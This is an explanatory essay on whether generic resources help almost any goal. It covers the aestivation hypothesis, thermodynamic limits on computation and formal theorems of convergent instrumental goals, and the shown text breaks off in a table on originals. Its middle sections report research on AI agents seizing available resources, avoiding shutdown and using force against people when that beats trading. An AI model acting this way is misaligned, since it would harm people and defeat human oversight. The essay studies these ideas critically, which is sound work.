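Sandberg and colleagues were trying to answer the Fermi question of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when the universe has had billions of years to produce them. Their *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, is that old civilizations have already spread through much of space and are now dormant. Like Bostrom, they assume that more resources help with nearly all goals, and they use computation as a general measure of how much value a civilization could create.

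The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the *cosmic microwave background*, radiation left over from the early universe. It is now at 2.7 kelvins and cools as space expands. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, should eventually hold the rate of expansion at a constant value H. The temperature then falls exponentially from its starting value T₀:

T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht)

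It halves about once every dozen billion years, but not forever. In an accelerating universe every observer has a horizon, beyond which lies a region whose light will never arrive. Physicists expect this horizon to give off extremely faint radiation of its own, at the temperature

T = ħH / 2πk

Sandberg and colleagues put this floor at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins and expect the background to reach it in about 1.4 × 10¹² years. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives a similar figure of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins.

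Today's background is about 10³⁰ times hotter than the floor temperature, so a joule used at the floor would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy then would allow more erasures than converting the mass of the whole observable universe today. The civilization could pause its minds so that the trillion-year wait felt like an instant.

The temperature floor also gives a civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the universe kept cooling at this pace forever, the civilization could always do better by waiting a little longer, so it would never spend its free energy.

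### Why nobody could collect the full gain

A computer must be warmer than its surroundings to get rid of the heat it produces. The power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a very cold computer has to work extremely slowly. Using the same energy over sixteen times as long halves the computer's temperature and doubles the number of bits it can erase.

Sandberg and colleagues apply this to a spherical computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, it would take around 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Protons may decay after about 10³⁴ years, which would destroy the computer. By then it would have erased only about 10¹⁷ bits. Erasing that many bits at room temperature takes 0.0003 joules.

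A civilization with that much energy would therefore run warmer. To use up all the ordinary matter in a supercluster in 10³³ years, it would have to run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. That is about 360,000 times colder than today's background radiation, so waiting would yield a gain of about 360,000 times rather than 10³⁰.

Sandberg and colleagues also consider computing at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which would allow about 270 million times as many erasures but take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. They consider this a sensible temperature at which to start using the energy, because below it quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable. The cosmic background radiation should cool to this temperature in about 270 billion years.

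### What an erasure uses up

Bennett and colleagues accept the Landauer bound but dispute how Sandberg and colleagues apply it. To find the assumption behind the argument, they built a model with four parts: a memory that gradually fills with random bits, a store of work, an infinite bath that cools over time, and a machine that erases the memory. In this model, waiting lets the same amount of work erase more bits, but only because the store is unusual. It can supply a huge amount of work but can't absorb any entropy, so all the entropy from the memory has to go into the bath at the bath's current temperature.

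Ordinary matter can absorb entropy, and the reply follows from this:

1. The entropy that leaves the memory has to go somewhere.
2. Any group of bodies with less than its maximum entropy has room for more.
3. A perfect machine can move the entropy there reversibly. Each erased bit then uses up one bit of the bodies' negentropy, while their total energy stays the same.
4. The background radiation plays no part in this exchange, so its temperature makes no difference to the rate.

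The most bits the agent can erase this way is the negentropy of the whole group of bodies divided by k ln 2.

For example, an engine running on the temperature difference between a kilogram of water at 80°C and another at 20°C can power the erasing machine, which passes the memory's entropy into the cooler water. Both kilograms end up at 50°C, with the same total energy as before. Their entropy has risen by about 36 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 3.8 × 10²⁴ bits. Mixing the two directly would also produce water at 50°C, but wouldn't erase any bits.

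Robin Hanson, the economist among the three, summarises the point in a blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. He writes that an agent can use its existing negentropy at any time "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

### When waiting does pay

Once the two kilograms of water are at the same temperature, an agent can't erase any more bits using the difference between them, but both are still much warmer than the sky. The agent can run an engine on that difference too, and in this case it does better by waiting.

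Suppose a reservoir has a constant heat capacity C and the bath is at temperature T. When the reservoir is at temperature T_R, a perfect engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat it draws into work. Adding this up as the reservoir cools to the temperature of the bath gives

W = CT(R − 1 − ln R)

where R is the reservoir's starting temperature divided by the bath's. Each erasure costs kT ln 2, so the number of bits the agent can erase is

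N = (C / k ln 2)(R − 1 − ln R)

Suppose the reservoir starts at 100 units of temperature and the bath falls from 10 to 1. An agent that acts at once has R = 10, so R − 1 − ln R is about 6.7. An agent that waits until the bath has cooled has R = 100, so R − 1 − ln R is about 94.4.

| Strategy | Bits erased, in units of C / k ln 2 |
|---|---|
| Erase as many bits as possible while the bath is at 10 | 6.7 |
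| Do that, then erase more when the bath reaches 1 | 13.4 |
| Wait, and erase bits only when the bath reaches 1 | 94.4 |

Waiting increases the work from the engine by only 41%. The rest of the gain comes from each erasure taking a tenth as much energy.

The impatient agent can't make up the difference by running its engine every time the bath cools slightly, because an engine working across a tiny temperature difference turns almost none of the heat into work. If the agent ran its engine after each of a hundred small steps as the bath cooled from 10 to 1, it would add only about 0.03 to its original 6.7. When R is very large, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

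The same formula shows why using up the differences *between* bodies early does not reduce the total amount of erasure. Suppose the agent has two reservoirs, at 150 and 50 units. If it waits until the bath reaches 1, they allow 144.0 and 45.1 units of erasure, or 189.1 in total. If it instead uses the difference between them immediately, it gets 0.3 units of erasure and both reservoirs end up at 100. When the bath reaches 1, they allow another 94.4 each, and the total is again 189.1.

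Bennett and colleagues are right that an agent can start erasing early without losing anything. But in this example the early erasures are less than 0.2% of the total, and the cold bath makes the rest possible. If a very cold bath will be available, an agent that wants the largest total should still expect to do most of its erasing late.

Bennett and colleagues argue that an agent gains by saving free energy for later only if two conditions hold. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from losing negentropy on its own. It must also have used up every disequilibrium within that matter, so that the matter is out of equilibrium only with the sky. The present universe, with its hot stars and cold dust, is far from this state.

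Even then, the agent might be able to postpone waiting. It could build a large insulated container around some of the background radiation and use that radiation as another reservoir. Entropy it put into the container would stay under its control, so it could reverse the step later, which it could not do after releasing entropy into the open sky. It would have to choose between spending free energy and waiting only when it ran out of matter for containers.

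The same reasoning applies to goals other than computation. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a civilization that wants to arrange matter into patterns, such as works of art the size of a galaxy. Friction would be unavoidable in moving the pieces, as error correction is in running a computer, and both use up negentropy.

Their model is crude, as they acknowledge. It treats the background as an infinite bath, but the radiation within reach of any one region may be able to absorb only a finite amount of entropy, and this could undermine both sides' conclusions. The exchange of heat with the background will also slow down as its photons thin out, and nobody knows how well an agent could insulate a reservoir for a trillion years. A photon mass far too small for any experiment to detect would matter at such temperatures as well. (They suggest, apparently in jest, that a powerful civilization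 could store its matter as dark matter, which hardly interacts with anything, and convert it back when needed.)

### Two currencies and the rate between them

Energy and negentropy are different resources, and an agent can run out of one while it still has plenty of the other. The two kilograms of water at 50°C have lost all their negentropy relative to each other but none of their energy. To use work to erase bits, the agent has to send the waste entropy somewhere, and the temperature of that place determines how many bits each joule can erase.

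Refrigerating the computer doesn't change the minimum free energy needed to erase a bit. Gurses points out that if an agent erases a bit in a cold machine and pumps the heat out to warmer surroundings, the minimum depends on the temperature of the surroundings. The quantum computers he discusses keep their qubits at about a hundredth of a kelvin but eventually release their heat at room temperature. A cold machine does make fewer errors, though, and Bennett and colleagues add that cooling it need not waste negentropy, because when the machine warms up again, the agent can in principle recover what it used.

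| Where the waste heat goes | Temperature | Most bits a joule can erase |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Space about 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is | 12 K | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| Today's microwave background | 2.7 K | 3.8 × 10²² |
| A black hole of a billion solar masses | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K | 1.7 × 10³⁹ |
| The cosmic horizon, after the background has cooled | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

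An agent can erase more bits per joule by moving somewhere colder instead of waiting. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) suggests that advanced civilizations might run swarms of computers in the cold outer parts of planetary systems, and that astronomers should look for their heat. At 10 kelvins, a joule erases thirty times as many bits as at room temperature. But colder computers need more matter for their radiators, because cold surfaces radiate weakly. Radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 kelvins and 425 square metres at 12 kelvins.

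The astronomer Jason Wright is less favourable to cold computing in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023), a study of structures that would surround a star to capture its light. According to Garrett, Wright found that doubling the computation of a complete shell takes sixteen times as much mass, so a civilization short of building material would do better with a small, hot structure near the star. Garrett replies that thin films might keep the required mass modest. The better design depends on whether energy or matter runs out first.

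Sandberg and colleagues mention large black holes, which are much colder than the cosmic background, as an alternative. A black hole of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. Matter also gains entropy when it collapses into a black hole. By a formula Gurses gives, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits of entropy, some twenty million times as much as the agent could dispose of by converting the same mass into heat and radiating it into today's background.

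Hanson argued in a 2014 mailing-list message, *for the fermi paradox fans*, that the maximum entropy of a region doesn't change as the universe expands, which leaves less reason to wait to spend free energy. Reaching that maximum usually takes a huge black hole, and he thought the time needed to build one and extract its energy would be the main influence on when agents spend their negentropy.

Recent papers treat the argument for waiting as disputed or build the reply into their own calculations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have objected both to its thermodynamics and to the opportunities a dormant civilization would miss. Garrett repeats the reply by Bennett and colleagues and adds that a dormant civilization would still need machines to monitor and maintain its property. Gurses limits the number of erasures per second to

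Ṡ / (k ln 2)

where Ṡ is the rate at which a civilization can dispose of entropy. It can put this entropy into a heat sink, into matter with low entropy, or into a reservoir of some other conserved quantity, such as the spins described earlier. Temperature doesn't appear in the formula at all. It comes in only when the agent uses a heat sink.

### If dark energy changes

The floor temperature depends on dark energy, and discoveries about the expansion of the universe have overturned such conclusions before. Gurses recounts that in 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that life could process an unlimited amount of information with a finite amount of energy in one type of universe that expands forever. After astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that the total amount of information processed would be finite. Gurses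 puts the limit at about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations for everything within one horizon, assuming the density of dark energy stays constant.

That assumption is now in some doubt. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. When the team combined its data with other observations, the evidence reached 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of supernovae it included. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery.

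These measurements cover past expansion, but the floor temperature depends on how dark energy behaves in the future. If its density fell to a quarter of today's value and stayed there, the final expansion rate and the floor temperature would both halve, and the maximum gain from waiting would double. If dark energy faded completely, there would be no fixed floor. Sandberg and colleagues say that a civilization should then wait until protons or black holes begin to decay, or until its own waste heat matters as much as the temperature of the sky.

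If dark energy instead grew without limit, it would eventually tear all structures apart in a "Big Rip", and the civilization would have to spend everything before then. They expect any Big Rip to be so far off that waiting would still make sense.

A moderate change in the temperature floor would make little practical difference, because the computers that could use up a supercluster's energy run at 10⁻⁸ kelvins or above, more than twenty orders of magnitude hotter than the floor. Erasing one bit also takes one bit of negentropy wherever the floor is.

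### What a waiting agent loses

Some resources are lost if they are left unused. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of its mass into light every second, and almost all of that light escapes into space. Like the impatient agent in the example above, an agent that leaves the stars burning releases entropy into a warm bath, but it erases no bits by doing so.

How much an agent loses by letting stars burn while it waits depends on its technology. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, which they consider negligible for a civilization that can turn any matter entirely into energy. But fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass, so an agent limited to fusion would lose roughly a tenth of the energy it could have extracted.

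About 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars is also lost to black holes, where an agent might still get at the energy but can't use the matter to build anything. Galactic winds blow gas into intergalactic space, and collisions between galaxies scatter gas and stars. According to one reply to Sandberg and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, even a dormant civilization would therefore want to round up stray stars and collect cosmic dust. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sandberg describes such losses as ticking clocks. His examples include deuterium, which formed mostly in the Big Bang and which stars are now using up.

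The expansion of space causes the largest loss. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it will cut a typical cluster of galaxies off from the others in about 120 billion years, less than a tenth of the way through the wait for the sky to reach its coldest. They estimate that a civilization confined to its own supercluster has about 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of matter, including dark matter. If it sent out probes at half the speed of light today, it could reach about 1,900 times as much.

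For this reason, the dormant civilizations in their hypothesis expand first and sleep afterwards. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling sky as a further incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already lukewarm and inert, which can serve as a reservoir or a container. The two groups disagree about when an agent should spend its resources, but both give reasons to gather them early.

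## Do more resources help almost any goal?

An agent that wants as much computation as possible can always use another galaxy, while one that wants only a warm bath has no use for a galaxy, though a little more energy would do it little harm. The idea that more resources help almost any goal rests on a simple fact about choice, which several writers have turned into theorems.

### More options can't hurt, if nothing else changes

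Suppose an agent can choose any plan in a set A, and extra resources enlarge the set to B, which contains every plan in A and some others. If V is how well a plan serves the agent's goal, then

max V over B ≥ max V over A

because the best plan in A is still available. A diner with £40 can order anything that a diner with £20 can, so the extra money can't force her to eat a worse meal. This holds whatever she likes to eat.

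But the two sides can be equal. If her favourite dish costs £12, the extra £20 makes no difference to her dinner. B also has to contain *every* plan in A, which is hard to meet when the agent must first gather the resources. If the diner works a late shift to earn the £20, the kitchen may be closed when she arrives. Gathering resources takes time, exposes the agent to accidents and may provoke others.

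The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. A theorem about resources is therefore informative only if it specifies when having more of them gives a gain greater than zero, or when that gain makes up for what is used in gathering them.

### A world made of regions

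Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to check Omohundro's claim that agents of almost any design would gather resources. It works like this:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it allocates there.
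3. Each action may change the state of its region, use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then use in any region.
4. When the agent stops, it adds up a score for the final state of each region. It chooses the plan with the highest total.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. If an agent cares about a garden and is indifferent to the quarry next door, anything it does in the quarry is for the sake of the garden.

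A *cheap lunch* is a plan within one region that gives the agent back everything it put in and something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, because the agent must have everything back at the end of each step, and a real panel takes months to repay its energy.)

Their first theorem says that if the quarry offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the quarry. This shows only that taking them does no harm. The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the highest score the agent can get outside the quarry without taking anything from it, and suppose that:

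- the quarry offers a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with some plan for the garden;
- the resources it yields are the ones that plan needs;
- the plan scores more than u.

Then *every* best plan takes something from the quarry. An agent that leaves the quarry alone scores at most u outside it. An agent that combines the cheap lunch with the garden plan scores more than u there, and the quarry itself adds the same amount to both totals, so the second agent scores higher overall.

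A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the quarry. If its scores for the quarry's best and worst states differ by Δu, the result still holds as long as the garden plan scores more than u + Δu. For example, an agent that mildly likes the quarry's wild flowers would still dig them up if the gain in the garden were large enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, under very general assumptions, rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". They use the model to answer a suggestion they attribute to Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere gives such a machine no reason to spare the Earth, unless stripping it would use more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 10⁸ joules of chemical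 energy in living matter. They expect the machine to trade with people only as long as it gains more by trading than by force.

### How much the theorem assumes

The second condition requires that what the agent collects in one region supplies what it needs in another, which is the claim the earlier sections have been testing. It fails if the garden needs water and the quarry yields only stone. The model can include technology as actions that swap some resources for others, but whoever uses the model has to decide which swaps are possible. The theorem therefore shows what follows if resources are convertible, but it is not evidence that they are.

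Other assumptions make gathering resources look easy. Moving resources between regions consumes nothing unless the modeller specifies otherwise. Only the final state counts, so it doesn't matter how long the gathering takes. The agent always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could do this, and that their model doesn't predict when a more limited agent would start to gather resources in this way.

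In the Bit Universe example, convertibility is perfect. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn any bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and can use one unit to turn a 0 anywhere into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every best plan burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

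How much the agent can gain by burning bits depends on how many 0s there are to fix. If the neglected region has 100 bits and there are only ten 0s elsewhere, the agent can burn ten bits, fix the ten 0s and reach the highest possible score. Burning the other ninety would neither raise nor lower its score. The second theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the agent takes *something*. To conclude that the agent takes "all available resources", we would have to assume a goal that always has a use for the next unit.

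### Goals drawn at random

Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree, without regions or physical resources. Some forks in the tree are the agent's choices, and others depend on chance. Each position offers a set of *lotteries*, which are lists of possible final outcomes with their probabilities. Like Omohundro's rational agent, Tarsney's agent always chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

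To represent our ignorance of what the agent wants, he draws the utilities at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other and rules out no pattern of utilities in advance. It also has no chance of producing an agent that values every outcome equally, since such an agent would have no goals. He then defines three strengths of convergence. Given a choice between two positions, a random agent may be

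- at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (*weak* convergence);
- more likely to choose it (*strict* convergence);
- certain to choose it, in the sense of having probability 1 (*absolute* convergence).

In each case, this has to hold however the utilities are drawn, within the conditions above.

Tarsney defines power in terms of the lotteries an agent can choose. In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Survival usually gives more power than death in this sense, because a living agent can choose to do nothing and can normally do other things too. This kind of power is strictly convergent, because some agents will want one of the extra lotteries and the rest lose nothing by having them.

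A more demanding sense of power requires the new position to improve on the old one in every direction. Suppose one position gives three outcomes an equal chance, and another also lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another would benefit from being able to do this. This second kind of power is absolutely convergent, and such an agent would accept some small risk to get it.

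If all-purpose resources fit any definition of power, they fit this one. More money, energy or computing power would give an agent this kind of power if it raised the chance of success at *whatever* the agent wanted. Tarsney warns that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". If extra energy can't make some outcome more likely, an agent that cares only about that outcome has no use for the energy. He also accepts that real choices rarely meet either definition, because nearly every option closes off something that another leaves open.

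He therefore tries looser definitions, which compare the sizes of two sets of lotteries regardless of which outcomes they contain. One position counts as more powerful than another if its set would include the other's after some relabelling of the outcomes. On this definition, power is only weakly convergent. It becomes strictly convergent if the definition also requires the relabelled set to fit inside the larger one with room to spare in every direction.

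### Why no ranking covers every choice

Even the looser definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Somewhat broader definitions are possible, but Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair without further information about the agent's goals. To prove this, he compares two kinds of influence. Suppose a company posts each employee to one of four towns and lets her choose between two schemes. Under the first, she rules out one town and the company draws lots among the other three. Under the second, she names a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6.

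| What the employee wants | Chance of a good posting if she strikes off a town | Chance of a good posting if she names a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere but one particular town | 1 | 5/6 |
| One particular town and nowhere else | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An employee who is easy to please should choose the first scheme, and one who is hard to please should choose the second. To predict which scheme a random employee will choose, we need to know which kind of employee is more common, and Tarsney's conditions on the draw don't determine that. So a ranking that covers every possible pair of positions can't be even weakly convergent.

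A currency needs a single number that ranks every amount by what it can be converted into. If an agent can turn X into Y without giving up anything else, then X offers everything that Y does, and the agent has no reason to prefer Y, whatever its goal. Twenty joules of work therefore rank above ten for every agent. But a power station without chips and a chip factory without power can't be converted into each other, at least not quickly, and which is better depends on what the owner wants to do. When neither of two stocks can be converted into the other, we can't say which one an agent would prefer without knowing its goals.

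An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no agent of Tarsney's kind would prefer a different position. Expected utility changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects most such agents to be tempted by it unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it.

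If future AI agents instead live among many strong rivals, as people do, seeking power will be dangerous and will rule out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks that in such a world, knowing that power is useful for many different goals may help us relatively little in predicting what these agents will do.

### Goals that fill up

A *saturating goal* gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount. Suppose that r units of resources serve a goal to the degree

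V(r) = 1 − e^(−r)

so that 1 would be perfect success. The first unit brings V to 0.63, and ten units bring it to 0.99995. Going from ten units to twenty adds about 0.00005. More resources still help, as the inequality at the start allows, but the agent would refuse to take even a one-in-20,000 risk of losing everything to get the second ten.

A fixed penalty c for each unit gathered, measured on the same scale as V, has a similar effect. The agent stops when a little more resource would add no more value than the penalty for gathering it, at r = ln(1/c). It stops at about 6.9 units when c is 0.001 and about 13.8 when c is 0.000001, so making the penalty a thousand times smaller only doubles how much the agent gathers.

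With Bostrom's self-copying probes, the agent would incur a loss only once, rather than steadily. In the example, an agent with ten units would launch a probe if the loss from doing so were less than the 0.00005 it stood to gain. It would then take over a large part of the universe for that gain, so a saturating goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour.

An extreme case is Bostrom's agent that wants just 32 paperclips and keeps checking them. Each test is much less useful than the last, but the agent is never quite certain, so it always has something to gain from another. Bostrom says it could keep acquiring resources for testing without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and if no other action had a higher expected utility.

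That proviso is very hard to meet, because the agent will eventually stop testing if each test carries any fixed loss or risk to its goal. Suppose it begins with a one-in-a-million doubt about its paperclips. Each test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt but has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the paperclips for good. Three tests reduce the doubt to one in a billion. A fourth would remove 0.9 billionths of doubt and add one billionth of risk, so the agent stops. If gathering the resources for a test might cause a fight or an accident, that risk counts too.

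An agent that cares only about paperclips, and to which extra resources have become nearly worthless, will stop gathering them if it faces a loss that doesn't shrink along with the gains, such as a risk to the paperclips it already has. It doesn't mind using up a mountain. Nor will it necessarily stop because gathering uses up resources. If it uses one unit to gain two, it comes out ahead however little it values a unit, because the unit it uses is worth as little to it as each unit it gains. Bostrom reasons similarly about an agent that discounts the future. Such an agent would now place almost no value on what a probe launched in 100 million years would bring it, but it would place just as little on the resources needed for the launch.

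Holding back can also be risky. If somebody might steal the paperclips, walls and guards are worth having. Whether a nearly satisfied agent should gather more depends on whether doing so would make what it has safer or less safe. That depends on the agent's neighbours and its technology, so we can't tell from the goal alone.

### One unbounded want is enough

Most people have more than one goal, so they may still have a use for more resources after most of their goals are satisfied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the far future would agree about what is good, considers how they might use vast wealth. Most self-interested wants saturate quickly, so extra resources soon add little. Wishes to do good saturate more slowly, and some may be *linear*, meaning twice the resources achieve twice as much. So people who become rich enough should spend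 almost all of any further wealth on whichever of their wants saturates most slowly.

For example, suppose someone spends x units on comfort and y on a linear want that matters very little to them, and the total value is

1 − e^(−x) + 0.001y

Suppose an agent wants comfort, which saturates, and something else whose value grows linearly with the resources spent on it. If it has ten units to spend, it does best to put about 6.9 into comfort and 3.1 into the linear want. If it has a thousand, the amount for comfort stays the same and the other 993 go to the linear want. An agent with a hundred saturating goals and one weak linear goal would therefore have a use for every galaxy it could reach.

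Selfish wants can also be linear. Forethought suggests that some people might like to own galaxies as collector's items, or think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. Today's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that people won't spend a larger share of their wealth on others as they get richer.

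Wants that saturate for each person can also be insatiable for a group. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, gives the example of wanting to be richer than everyone else. One person could satisfy this want completely, but if many people have it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

### Bounded and unbounded views of value

Moral views differ in the same way. On an *unbounded* view, a world with twice as many equally happy people might be twice as good, without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines a simple *bounded* view by

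V = f(total wellbeing)

where f always rises but never passes a ceiling. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free from war and needless suffering. If that world is already near the ceiling, resources from other galaxies can add little. The paper's authors find this intuitive. They would not give up a guarantee of the utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

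On a bounded view, though, how much good an action does depends on how much wellbeing the universe already contains, including that of ancient societies and distant aliens, which seems irrelevant to what anyone should do today. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, anything humans do will change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the smooth curve relating total wellbeing to value is almost straight. Someone with a bounded view would then rank their options much as someone with an unbounded, linear view does, preferring whichever adds the most wellbeing.

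A limit on how good a world can be also doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. According to the paper, a hell ten times as large seems many times worse, even if a utopia ten times as large seems only slightly better. Someone who accepts both judgements could still use more resources to prevent suffering long after running out of ways to make a good world better.

Whether agents' views are bounded or unbounded affects how easily they can share resources. Forethought imagines that one group would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the second group takes all the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups with linear views are much harder to satisfy together, because every galaxy one receives is a loss to the other unless the same use of matter serves both.

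### From useful to pursued

Even when resources would help an agent achieve its goal, it takes a further argument to show that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They consider every way of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world. They prove that a position with more options does better than one with fewer options in at least as many of these arrangements as it does worse. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so most of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

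Thorstad replies by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most of the swaps favour going there. Developers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. This may seem absurd because a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike and value them alike. But then we can't predict much about what an agent will do by counting its options. The same applies to resources, since a thousand new uses for hydrogen give an agent no reason to acquire it if the agent doesn't care about any of them.

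He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by swapping rewards. Someone who prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her would prefer robbing her if the values of those two options were swapped. That doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the person's options doesn't make a crime more likely. Upbringing shapes people's values and training shapes machines' values, so neither set of values resembles a random draw.

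Tarsney would agree that his random agents are a model of ignorance. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much we do know. Thorstad points out that language models understand moral instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it controlled a laboratory.

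Training can also produce the opposite mismatch, in which an agent pursues a resource that no longer helps. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

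## Which goals need something that generic resources cannot replace?

A machine that could build any kind of object would not help a child who wants the dog next door, because another dog with the same coat and temper won't do. A *particular good* is something an agent values as that very object, place, person or moment, so a duplicate does not replace it. For related reasons, it is also hard to convert generic resources into a high place in a ranking or another person's free choice.

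### Originals

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a gallery could scrape the paint off a good portrait and reuse the canvas for a slightly better one. Someone who cares only about how much beauty the gallery contains should agree, but Cohen's conservative would refuse.

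Cohen describes two attitudes that could lie behind the refusal. One is to value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as a visitor might value the portrait without having any connection to the painter or the sitter. The other is to value a thing because of its relation to oneself. A woman who has drunk from the same chipped mug for thirty years may want to keep it without expecting anyone else to care. (He also considers, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.)

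Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as not absolute, so Cohen's conservative might give up the portrait for something much better. The better thing would compensate for losing the portrait without replacing it. An agent that wants several things may accept enough of one to make up for losing another. But if it wants only this portrait, no amount of anything else will make up for the loss.

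*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge an action by how much value results from it, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The better portrait is then not better overall, because it lacks the old one's history. The paper grants that people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create more value of the same kind.

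Some goals require an object with a particular history, which free energy can't supply. The theorems that establish free energy as an all-purpose resource are about physical states, and having a certain past is not a physical state. Two canvases could match atom for atom even though Rembrandt painted only one of them. An agent could not identify the original by measuring the canvases, and no process that starts today could make the other one the original.

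### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested how early in life people start to prefer originals. They showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped in a replica from behind a screen.

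The first study compared toys that children were strongly attached to, such as one they slept with every night, with toys that were merely favourites. Of the 22 strongly attached children, four refused to let the machine copy their toy and 13 agreed but then turned down the copy, so 17 insisted on the original (Allan, 2017, *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment*). Children were more willing to accept a copy of a favourite toy.

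The numbers are small, and a child might want the original back because she distrusts the machine. The second study makes that explanation less likely. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought the copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy. If they had only distrusted the machine, they should have valued both copies less than the originals.

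Adults make similar judgements. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect duplicates. Each person rated one original object and its duplicate on what each was worth in money, how much they would like to own it and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the duplicate's average score as a share of the original's.

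| Object | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 51% | 82% |
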